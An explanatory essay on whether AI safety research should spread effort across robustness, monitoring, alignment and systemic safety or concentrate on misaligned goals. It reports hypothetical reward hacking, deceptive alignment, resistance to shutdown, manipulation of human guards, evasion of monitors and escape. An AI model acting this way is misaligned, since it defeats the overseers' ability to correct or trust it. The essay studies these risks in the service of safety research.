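# Broad AI safety portfolios or a concentrated focus on misaligned goals

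## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers and funders disagree about how to divide their effort. Some favour a broad portfolio, which spreads the work over several kinds of failure, while others favour a concentrated focus on goal misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. Both groups are concerned about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, although a broad portfolio usually covers lesser harms too. People also disagree about how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites some estimates that put the chance in single-digit percentages over the next century.

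### Ten research posts

Suppose a funder can pay for ten research posts and has to divide them among robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed these four headings for research on machine learning (ML), the method behind current AI, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The two sides might fill the posts like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

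| Area | What the researchers try to do | Broad portfolio | Concentrated focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Build systems that withstand unusual, extreme or hostile inputs | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring | Detect dangerous behaviour, hidden functions or misuse before they do harm | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Give systems the goals that people intend | 3 | 8 |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the setting where AI is used, such as weak cyberdefence or poor decision-making | 2 | 1 |

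The case for a broad split rests on the view that no single area of research is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with the right goals can still act badly when it meets an event unlike anything in its training, and that an attacker can still break into the software it runs on. They conclude that safety needs research on "all four problems, not just one". This need not mean equal shares. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, Hendrycks explained that instead of calling for "interpretability" (research into the inner workings of models) in general, the group had chosen narrower problems that were more tractable and more neglected. An appendix to their paper rates problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness, and a funder who followed such ratings could end up with a fairly uneven split.

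In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a reason for the other column. Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, and thinks that almost nobody is working on this problem. A follow-up essay went through about a dozen research plans and concluded that most of the field's working hours went to something else. The eight alignment posts would be split between projects, because Soares would start to think the odds favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attempts at the central problem. The monitoring post might go to interpretability, where Soares wants more effort. The systemic post might go to someone working on agreements between AI developers, which Soares supports but doubts can be reached. Robustness gets no posts in this example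 because Soares agrees with Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, that making a present-day image classifier more cautious has little in common with making a far more capable system safe.

A funder with a broad portfolio hedges by supporting work on several kinds of AI failure. A funder focused on misaligned goals also hedges, but by supporting several approaches to that one problem.

### The four problem areas

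Hendrycks and colleagues describe most of their scheme in terms of hazards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A blizzard is a hazard to a self-driving car, and so is a person who tampers with road signs.

Robustness research is about making AI systems withstand hazards, and stop signs show why this is hard. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden behind a branch or displayed on a panel of lights. Sometimes a self-driving car should ignore one, such as when a traffic officer holds it upside down or when it is printed on a shirt. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and one mistake can kill someone. Other inputs come from adversaries, meaning agents that look for weak points in a safeguard and adapt to it. For example, a criminal may keep rewriting a piece of malware until the detector lets it through.

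Monitoring means finding hazards before they cause harm. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows, in a face-recognition system that controls the door to a building. The system works properly until the attacker arrives wearing a particular piece of jewellery, and then it opens the door. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, since the system behaves correctly in almost every situation. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers. A few doctored images on a public website may be enough, if the developer later collects training data there. Monitoring also covers abilities that no one planted. The language model GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had not explicitly trained it to.

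The standard example of an alignment failure comes from a boat-racing game. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for hitting targets along the course, assuming it would have to finish the race to collect them. The agent found a loop of targets it could hit repeatedly, and it scored highly while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, class this as specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it. "Get the coin" and "go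 right" had fitted the training equally well. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as wanted during training while holding other goals.

Systemic safety concerns risks from an AI system's surroundings. A bug in conventional software could let an autonomous system fall into the wrong hands even if it had good goals and sound judgement, so one proposal is to use ML to detect intruders and patch insecure code. Another is to build forecasting tools for political and military leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were dependable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstandings and political turbulence.

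These areas overlap. If a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city, Hendrycks and colleagues class that as a robustness problem. Gabriel and colleagues would probably call it a goal-related failure, since the assistant competently does the wrong thing. Work in one area can also serve another. If developers train a second AI model to score an agent's behaviour, the agent may find and exploit errors in the scoring. Making the scorer harder to exploit is robustness research aimed at goal misalignment. Counting posts by heading is therefore a rough measure of where effort goes.

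The 2021 paper compares the areas to slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another, each with holes in different places. This illustrates defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. The weak point of this approach is common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several safeguards fail together.

### One area of four, or the whole problem

Much of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". Hendrycks and colleagues use it for one of four areas of AI safety. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, an overview of the available measures, likewise calls alignment "only one class of strategy". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it narrowly on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want. An assistant that tries to book the right flight but books the wrong one is incompetent but still aligned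 by this definition.

In *AI alignment*, an online reference entry with several editors, Yudkowsky uses "alignment" for the overarching topic of developing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them has good outcomes. Under this definition, robustness and monitoring count as alignment wherever they help with such machines. A funder who devoted all ten posts to alignment in this sense could employ the same people as a funder with a broad portfolio, provided they all worked on advanced systems.

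That resolves some apparent disagreements, but not Soares's, which is about goals in particular. Soares lists technical, sociopolitical and moral hurdles and expects that humanity needs a lot of things to go right. But some of the technical hurdles seem more central to Soares, above all how to aim an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human-like breadth of ability, at any chosen goal. Soares thinks this is harder than choosing the goal.

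### From 2016 to 2022

The four areas had a predecessor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems that researchers could start on at once, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
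- Scalable oversight: it should throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, without asking the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into a power socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

All five are accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from causes such as a wrong objective or a careless training process. They did not cover deliberate attacks. They supported work on security, privacy and policy but left it to others. They also avoided talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and could make it needlessly speculative.

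A year later, Krakovna (2017) argued for a different kind of portfolio in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. The essay sorts research by its assumptions about whether future systems will resemble present ones, whether people should write down an objective directly or have a system learn it from human feedback, and whether one unified agent is easier to make safe than a collection of separate modules. Since nobody knows the answers, Krakovna argued, different teams should work from different assumptions so that at least some of them turn out to be right. Krakovna defended MIRI's somewhat controversial research because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Someone who favors a concentrated focus could agree with most of this argument.

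The value of near-term safety work, which addresses failures of AI systems already in use, also depends on Krakovna's question of how closely future systems will resemble today's. The more they share, the more of that work should carry over. Krakovna added that researchers might learn general lessons from tests on present systems even if future ones turn out to be quite different.

By 2021 the list had become wider. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* presented its list as a revision of the 2016 one with five years of hindsight, and two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new list added attackers, hidden functions and the institutions that handle AI. Gabriel and colleagues similarly say that the earlier list deals more directly with alignment and robustness, while the later one has a wider idea of what safety includes.

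Both positions appeared in print in 2022. Hendrycks and a co-author proposed a programme called Pragmatic AI Safety, which gave weight to technical and social factors. The social factors included safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine how seriously an organisation treats danger. Soares's essays represented the other position. Broad surveys of the field have continued to appear since then. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides the field into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervention. Loss of control over AI is one of seven topics in its chapter on risk assessment.

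### Three separate questions

People debating whether AI safety work should be broad or concentrated tend to conflate three questions: which failure is most likely to be catastrophic, where the next researcher would help most, and what the whole field should look like.

The question of which AI failure is most likely to be catastrophic is a factual one. A person can answer "goal misalignment" without knowing who is working on which problems.

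Where the next researcher would help most depends on the marginal return, which is how much one more unit of effort reduces risk. Suppose goal misalignment carries five times as much risk as weak cyberdefence, but a thousand people already work on misalignment and only ten on cyberdefence. The eleventh person in cyberdefence may well do more good than the thousand-and-first in alignment. If instead ten people worked on misalignment and a thousand on cyberdefence, the case for alignment would be overwhelming. Soares's complaint is partly of this kind, since Soares thinks the central problem is of about normal scientific difficulty and blames the poor outlook on how few people are attempting it.

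The overall mix of work in the field depends on everyone's combined effort, and one funder controls little of that. A funder who wants a balanced field but finds it tilted towards robustness has good reason to put all ten posts into alignment. Another may want most of the field to work on goal misalignment, but spend the money on cyberdefence because the large laboratories already cover misalignment. To an outsider, each funder seems to belong to the opposite camp.

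It also matters which field one looks at. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, researchers who reviewed peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023 reported that the papers covered a wide range of topics and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Soares judged a much smaller community, many of whose members talk about extinction constantly, and found that it too mostly worked on other things.

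The two sides disagree about how much weight to give alignment relative to other safety problems. Few people hold either position in pure form. The 2021 list includes alignment, and Pragmatic AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-wrote, presents its programme as a complement to existing approaches. On the other side, Soares calls a solution to the central problem "necessary but not sufficient" and endorses work on other real problems. These statements are compatible with each other and with many ways of filling ten posts, but a funder who gave alignment five could expect complaints from both sides.

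Alignment research itself is varied. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe the open problems they thought important, and sorted their answers into several broad categories. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas to long-standing worries about advanced AI. It lists thirteen agendas under the worry that a superintelligence could hack the software meant to supervise it, eight under the worry that an AI could escape a sealed environment, and three under the worry that humanlike goals could be unsafe. Under the 2021 scheme, much of the work on the first two worries would probably count as monitoring or systemic safety.

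## Why spread effort across many safety problems?

Supporters of a broad portfolio have four main arguments for it. They often run them together, but each has its own premises:

| Argument for spreading effort | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Research teams should work from different assumptions | Nobody knows what advanced AI systems will be like |
| Disasters have many contributing factors | The factors interact, so neglecting some of them undermines work on the rest |
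| Neglect is expensive | Problems become disproportionately costly the longer they wait |
| Researchers can specialise while the field diversifies | Researchers tend to agree about what looks best, and crowding makes each extra person less useful |

Someone who knew exactly how future AI systems would work could dismiss the argument about assumptions and still accept that disasters have many contributing factors. Even a reader who thought each disaster had a single cause could worry about starting on problems too late. The argument about specialists depends more on the others, because it explains how sensible individual choices can produce a lopsided field, but that only matters if the neglected work was worth doing.

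### Covering different assumptions

Krakovna proposed that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about advanced AI. By this standard, an approach that probably won't work can still deserve support if it prepares for a possibility that other teams ignore.

The main example is how closely future systems will resemble current ones. If they use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, they would probably find cleverer ways to collect rewards without doing the task, as present-day agents already do in cases like the boat race. Researchers who expect this resemblance often think that the remaining breakthroughs will mostly combine existing techniques, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. They have good reason to experiment on current systems. Researchers who doubt the resemblance have more reason to derive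 safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs.

In 2017 Krakovna judged that safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity than those at MIRI. MIRI's work on the foundations of AI also assumed a single unified agent. Under Krakovna's test, a funder who thought MIRI was probably wrong on both counts could still pay for its research because its assumptions were unusual.

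Krakovna also listed gaps. Few people were studying modular systems or less popular learning methods. Work on reward hacking was almost all abstract and needed more experiments, while work on side effects needed a clearer formal definition of a side effect. One suggestion for finding neglected ideas was for grantmakers to discard weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery.

A more recent survey points to another possible gap, in expertise on AI systems other than language models. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 took part. All four areas concerning other kinds of systems, including robots and machine vision, received too few ratings to analyse. This may partly reflect the survey's emphasis on language models. Still, if the next important AI systems work differently, a field of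 language-model specialists would be poorly prepared.

Krakovna's argument is a persuasive reason to fund one team when an assumption is plausible and nobody is working from it, but it offers little help in deciding whether to fund a second or a twentieth. It also doesn't establish which assumptions are reasonable. Most of the gaps on Krakovna's list concern how to give AI systems suitable goals, so a funder could fill several of them without paying for any work on cyberdefence or attacks on image classifiers.

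### Many contributing factors

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) describe twelve research areas and decline to call any one the most important "for reasons of diversification". The essay is part of the Pragmatic AI Safety programme. Another part of the programme explains the case for diversification, starting with how accidents happen in complex systems such as power grids and financial markets.

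Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that catastrophes in complex systems need several small failures to coincide. Each failure is necessary but only the combination is sufficient, so Cook thinks it is a mistake to look for a "root cause" afterwards. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates this. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. An investigator who blamed only the design, the inspections or the competition would be partly right.

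*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* lists similar factors for AI, including how many people and computers a safety team has, whether a company rewards safety work, how much a safety feature costs to add, and whether operators have heard so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. A researcher who made safety features cheaper might help prevent a disaster without knowing which one. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who wrote the paper, therefore think it simplistic to demand that every project show how it directly reduces risk.

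Pragmatic AI Safety makes the stronger claim that the factors multiply. A technical solution to goal misalignment would prevent a catastrophe only if it were cheap enough to use, if the developers who first built advanced AI adopted it, and if no one else released an unsafe system. On this view, working only on the most important factor amounts to setting the others to zero, which makes the whole product zero.

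This is right about some situations and wrong about others. Suppose that two things must both go right for AI to be safe, and that each has an independent 50% chance. The chance of success is 25%. A funder can either add 40 percentage points to one of them or add 20 to each:

- Concentrating gives 0.9 × 0.5, a 45% chance of success.
- Spreading gives 0.7 × 0.7, a 49% chance of success.

Now suppose that two things must both go wrong before there is a disaster, again with an independent 50% chance each. The chance of disaster is 25%, and the funder can remove 40 points from one or 20 from each:

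- Concentrating leaves 0.1 × 0.5, a 5% chance of disaster.
- Spreading leaves 0.3 × 0.3, a 9% chance of disaster.

So when factors multiply, spreading effort works better if every factor is needed for success, and concentrating it works better if every factor is needed for disaster, assuming each point of improvement takes the same effort. Pragmatic AI Safety describes the first case. Cook's accidents are examples of the second, because if each small failure is necessary, reliably preventing any one of them would prevent the accident.

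Hendrycks and Mazeika's own formula, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, can also support a concentrated focus. A chemical company, for instance, can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* links alignment to the hazard from the model itself, monitoring to exposure, and robustness to vulnerability, while systemic safety can affect all three. If alignment research could bring the model's hazard to zero, the risk from that hazard would also be zero, however poor the monitoring was.

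Hendrycks and Mazeika would object that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction" and isn't meant for arithmetic. But that reply weakens the claim that neglecting a factor sets the product to zero. If all we know is that the factors interact, we don't know how much harm neglecting one would do.

In practice, a factor that safety funders ignore is also rarely at zero, because other people have their own reasons to work on it. Banks and software companies, for example, pay for cyberdefence whatever AI safety funders do. This argument for spreading effort is strongest for factors that no one else will work on.

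The opposing argument also has a weak point, since it requires someone to bring a factor close to zero and keep it there. In *Conclusion*, which ends a chapter on complex systems in a later textbook, Hendrycks describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that will need continuing effort, rather than a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution. If so, some goal misalignment will always remain and the other factors will keep mattering, but the case for solving goal misalignment first becomes much stronger if it does have a lasting solution. Cook's observations can't settle whether it does, because they concern systems that people continuously operate and repair.

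### The cost of waiting

Pragmatic AI Safety also argues that the harm from neglecting a problem grows faster than the length of the neglect. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years. Neglecting a problem for ten years would then cause 100 units of harm, while dealing with it after five years and again after ten would limit the harm to 25 units in each period, or 50 in total. A field that regularly attends to many problems would therefore allow less harm than one that leaves most of them until they are urgent.

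There is some evidence that early work matters. According to a report for the US Department of Defense, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The Internet's designers meant it as an academic tool and gave little thought to security, and engineers have spent decades patching it. Solutions may also need years of scrutiny. A published proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, went unchallenged for years before someone found a flaw. These cases show that delay can be harmful, but not how fast the harm grows or that it grows at the same rate for every AI problem.

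The programme's historical example comes from AI safety itself. By its account, until a few years before 2022, safety researchers put a very large share of their effort into reinforcement learning, partly because it seemed more general, since one can restate an ordinary problem of learning from examples as a reinforcement learning problem. Most machine learning researchers concentrated on other kinds of deep learning, which produced the large language models. The two authors think it might have been far better if more safety researchers had worked on those methods earlier.

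This is a fair criticism, but it supports Krakovna's argument better than it supports a broad portfolio. The researchers had bet on one kind of AI system, which is different from betting on one kind of failure. They could have divided their time equally among robustness, monitoring and alignment for reinforcement learning agents and still prepared for the wrong systems. Working only on misaligned goals, but in several kinds of system, would have avoided the mistake.

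The bet also looks better now than it did in 2022. Krakovna mentions one product of that period, a method for teaching an AI agent to do a backflip using reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI companies later used the same approach to make language models more helpful and less harmful. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and O'Brien and colleagues note that such models have raised new safety questions. Some of the early work therefore turned out to be relevant. To support the claim that catching up gets harder for safety researchers, the example would also need an estimate of how much harder it became, and the programme gives none.

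It may sometimes be sensible to wait before working on a problem. For example, an AI system might break a goal into smaller ones and end up pursuing those at the expense of the original. Woodside and Hendrycks thought that research on controlling this would not be tractable until AI became more capable. In a related area, researchers build small, deliberately misaligned models to study misalignment. By early 2025, the 14 experts who rated this area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave it an average tractability score of 3.86 out of 5. A large programme on the subject in 2022 might have achieved less per researcher than one that began three years later.

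The argument about neglect can also favour a concentrated focus. If almost nobody is working on the central alignment problem, as Soares believes, then that is where the harm from neglect is building up.

### Specialists in a diversified field

A field can have a broad portfolio even if each researcher specialises. Pragmatic AI Safety says that most of the value of research comes from a few exceptional successes, and that an individual may have the best chance of one by specialising. But if a thousand researchers hold similar opinions and each chooses the area that looks best, they will crowd into a few areas, even though each choice seemed reasonable. Pragmatic AI Safety compares this to an investor who puts all their money into one favourite investment, although critics dispute the comparison.

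Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that if the whole community followed their ratings of research problems in the same way, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded.

Woodside and Hendrycks produced a later set of ratings, with one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are five of their twelve areas:

| Area | What the researchers try to do | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
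|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | Stop models from gaining more power than they need | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | Make models assert only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Notice unusual events and unfamiliar hazards | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberdefence | Use machine learning to protect computer systems | 2 | 3 | 3 |

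Alignment includes power-averseness, honesty and two areas concerned with ethics, all four of which received the top rating for both importance and neglectedness. In 2022 only a handful of people were working on power-averseness, whereas one paper on adversarial robustness already had more than 10,000 citations. Honest AI and adversarial robustness have the same scores for importance and tractability, but honesty is less crowded, which is a reason for the next researcher to choose it. The best-known advocates of a broad portfolio thus gave reasons to add people to alignment before robustness, and did not treat all areas as deserving equal effort.

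Their ratings also don't support putting everything into alignment. Cyberdefence scores lower for importance, but it is just as neglected as honesty and easier to make progress on. A funder would have to decide how much importance to give up for an extra dot of tractability, and the dots are too coarse to determine this. Three dots for neglectedness could mean that five or fifty people are working on a problem.

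The scores also change. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave adversarial robustness two dots for importance, later raised to three, and anomaly detection three for tractability, later lowered to two. The later ratings focus specifically on existential risk, which might explain some of the difference. Even so, a funder who used them to set precise funding shares would be relying heavily on rough judgements.

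Woodside and Hendrycks also limited their 2022 list to problems that suit experiments on machine learning systems and that researchers can study without making AI generally more capable. This leaves out much of the theoretical work that Krakovna wanted done. A funder persuaded by Krakovna's essay and one who follows this list might both have broad portfolios with little overlap.

In their survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to score each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. Among the 76 areas with enough responses, evaluating deception and related behaviour came third and monitoring language-model agents came fourth. Debate, an alignment method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, came 32nd, and adversarial robustness to small changes in the input came 65th. If these experts are right,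 a good portfolio would focus heavily on evaluation and monitoring, which neither of the illustrative funders in the previous section did.

These rankings are fragile, though. Only four people rated deception evaluation, and only four rated adversarial robustness. Respondents chose the categories they knew about, so some may have been scoring their own speciality. The survey didn't cover neglectedness, and it defined a severe harm as one that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. An area could score well by that standard while doing little to prevent human extinction.

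The best choice of problems also depends on the size of the budget. Survey respondents considered what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve. Access control, which limits who can use a system and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such problems need larger and longer programmes. A government with $500 million might therefore put access control near the top of its list, while a small foundation would be right not to fund it.

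None of the four arguments determines how large each area's share of effort should be. "Many factors matter" is compatible with giving ten areas one post each, or with giving alignment seven posts and three other areas one each. Pragmatic AI Safety accepts that some areas should get nothing. It says that interactions among other variables are no reason to give resources to a variable unconnected to the problem, and that some popular research may be of no use against existential risk even if researchers present it as useful.

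Much of the practical disagreement is about which areas fall into that category. Soares would probably include work on today's image classifiers. Woodside and Hendrycks believe that adversarial robustness is connected to the problem, because a capable AI could exploit errors in a model that judges its behaviour by human values. They study attacks on images partly because those are stronger than attacks on text and so give a better idea of what a powerful optimiser could do. But they also list the serious criticism that researchers have so far carried over little from defending image models to defending text models.

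## Why concentrate on misaligned goals?

Soares would leave more areas out of a safety budget than Woodside and Hendrycks would. The reason is a view of what would happen if developers built a very capable AI system with the wrong goals: other safeguards would fail to stop it, and people might never get a second chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, gave a long defence of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty reasons for pessimism. Its core comes down to five claims:

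| Claim | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Capable AI systems will pursue goals | Misalignment matters |
| Training does not reliably fix which goals they pursue | Misalignment matters |
| Most goals give a system reasons to gain power and resist correction | Misalignment matters |
| A sufficiently capable system can defeat outside safeguards | Effort should concentrate on goals |
| The first such failure may be irreversible | Effort should concentrate on goals |

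Supporters of a broad portfolio can agree that misalignment matters. Woodside and Hendrycks, for example, expect AI systems with long-range plans to have reasons to gather power. The case for concentration also depends on the claims that safeguards would fail and that the harm would be irreversible. If monitoring could catch a misaligned system in time, or if people could recover from its first serious attack, a funder would have good reason to pay for monitoring and recovery too.

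The argument doesn't require certainty. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it were true, would put the chance of all five being true at about 33%, which is still an enormous risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than that. Soares rejects the idea that people should work on a tiny risk just because the stakes are high.

### Why a capable system might seek power

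Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with systems that could do something as difficult as designing new nanotechnology. Nobody could train an AI on a million failed attempts at that, so the system would have to work out for itself which actions lead to the result. Eric Drexler has proposed avoiding this by dividing the work among narrow AI services, none of which has long-term goals of its own. Soares replied in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain a general intelligence, along with the whole alignment problem.

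The main argument that training won't give a system the intended goals is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people hunger and sexual desire rather than the goal of leaving descendants. Those desires led to more descendants in earlier conditions, but once people understood reproduction, they invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal. Human feedback adds further errors, because people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, and a system that learns to maximise their ratings also learns what those mistakes are.

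In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that evolution is the wrong analogy for AI training. The three, who work at the AI company Mechanize, were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, which often succeeds in passing on values. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

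The upbringing analogy is also imperfect, because a child starts with inherited emotions and social instincts that an AI system lacks. Neither comparison can establish how reliably training will shape the goals of a system much more capable than today's.

If a system has the wrong goals, it will probably have reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, because these help with almost any task. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. MIRI tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

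These incentives are strongest for goals that take a long time to achieve. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that developers were applying reinforcement learning to tasks of a week at most. He therefore expects models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than develop ambitions that would make seizing power worthwhile. His argument would be weaker if developers started training models on much longer tasks.

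### When safeguards come too late

Yudkowsky compares people guarding a superintelligence to thirteenth-century people looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even with the correct plans, they wouldn't see why the air came out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics. A system that understood human minds much better than people do could manipulate its guards in ways they wouldn't recognise. He also warns against training a model to avoid setting off a detector of dangerous thoughts, since this partly rewards thoughts that the detector misses.

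Woodside and Hendrycks list related objections to their own research areas, although they don't endorse all of them. One objection to anomaly detection is that spotting a rogue model when it's "virtually unstoppable" won't help anyone stop it. Another is that detection protects against a dangerous system without making the system safer, and that prevention is better than protection for high-risk technologies. A similar criticism of cyberdefence is that if nobody can control a powerful AI, it makes little difference who steals it.

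The objection about timing is weaker the earlier the warning comes. An alarm is nearly useless once a system has copied itself to thousands of computers, but it could be very valuable while developers are still testing a weaker version. Woodside and Hendrycks want detectors that give plenty of notice and catch rogue systems while the harm is still small. Yudkowsky answers that no one learns how to build a safe system from a warning. If one company abandons a dangerous model, a less careful company may build its own two years later.

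Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated this and other claims from Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Several mostly agreed that a warning would be insufficient, but one added that proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would completely change the debate inside companies and governments. That seems right, and it makes detection more useful than Yudkowsky allows, because the less careful company might also respond to the proof.

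Preferring prevention makes sense when both options are available, but it's a weaker guide while nobody knows how to guarantee a system's goals. Shah expects Google DeepMind will probably defend the safety of its Gemini models in the medium term with arguments from "control", an approach in which developers assume a model might be misaligned and try to stop it from doing serious harm. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence and still want this protection against the less capable systems that come before it.

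The claim about irreversibility is the most important one to Yudkowsky. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. *AGI Ruin* argues that alignment is difficult because, without one, researchers must find methods that work on the "first critical try", when failure would kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there's no sharp line between being harmless and being unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and correct mistakes. They point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them.

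A long middle stage would help, but developers would also need its lessons to apply to later systems. Yudkowsky thinks some problems will appear only when a system has a real opportunity to defeat its creators. If a system behaves well when it would lose a fight, developers still don't know how it would behave if it could win. Researchers can imitate that situation, and most of the DeepMind commenters on this point were fairly hopeful about learning from the imitations.

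### The sharp left turn

Soares doubts that the lessons will carry over because of the "sharp left turn", the point when an AI system masters subjects far outside its training, such as biotechnology, and its abilities generalize further than its intended goals.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from games and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes much more capable. Checking its beliefs against evidence still works in new situations, but the system is no longer willing to be shut down, because it can now see that a shutdown would interfere with everything else it's trying to do. It may begin deceiving the staff.

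Training corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects bad goals. A system with false beliefs will make bad predictions in almost any setting, so many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing similar pushes it towards human goals. Understanding physics is useful whether a system's goal is to make paperclips or to help people flourish. Yudkowsky compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic and then training it to answer 555 to 222 + 222. The system might give that answer throughout training, but it would probably stop making the exception when it met new problems.

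This doesn't require an AI that rewrites its own code. Humans overtook chimpanzees without redesigning their brains, and much of what people now know comes from culture rather than genes. An AI might likewise gain abilities by reasoning and accumulating knowledge, and its developers' training would then no longer shape every improvement.

Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers split the idea into three main claims: a system's abilities extend to many new areas, alignment methods that used to work stop working, and people fail to intervene. The change could be sudden but doesn't have to be. Their own broader account of the risk included wide-ranging abilities and people failing to intervene. It left out the claim that alignment methods would stop working altogether, but probably depended on a weaker version, such as interpretability tools failing to detect deception.

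The eight DeepMind raters disagreed about whether capabilities generalise further than alignment. One suggested that "help this agent" might be simple enough for a system to retain as it became more capable. The possible implications the raters listed for their own work included interpretability, cooperation between developers and better monitoring of capabilities, and they didn't conclude that everyone should work on goals.

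In the 2025 interview, Shah called an unexpected jump in capability from one model to the next "pretty unlikely", because progress had been fairly smooth. But Shah thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a great deal between versions, since small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. If so, good behaviour could be fragile even without a sharp left turn, and it would be worth checking each new version.

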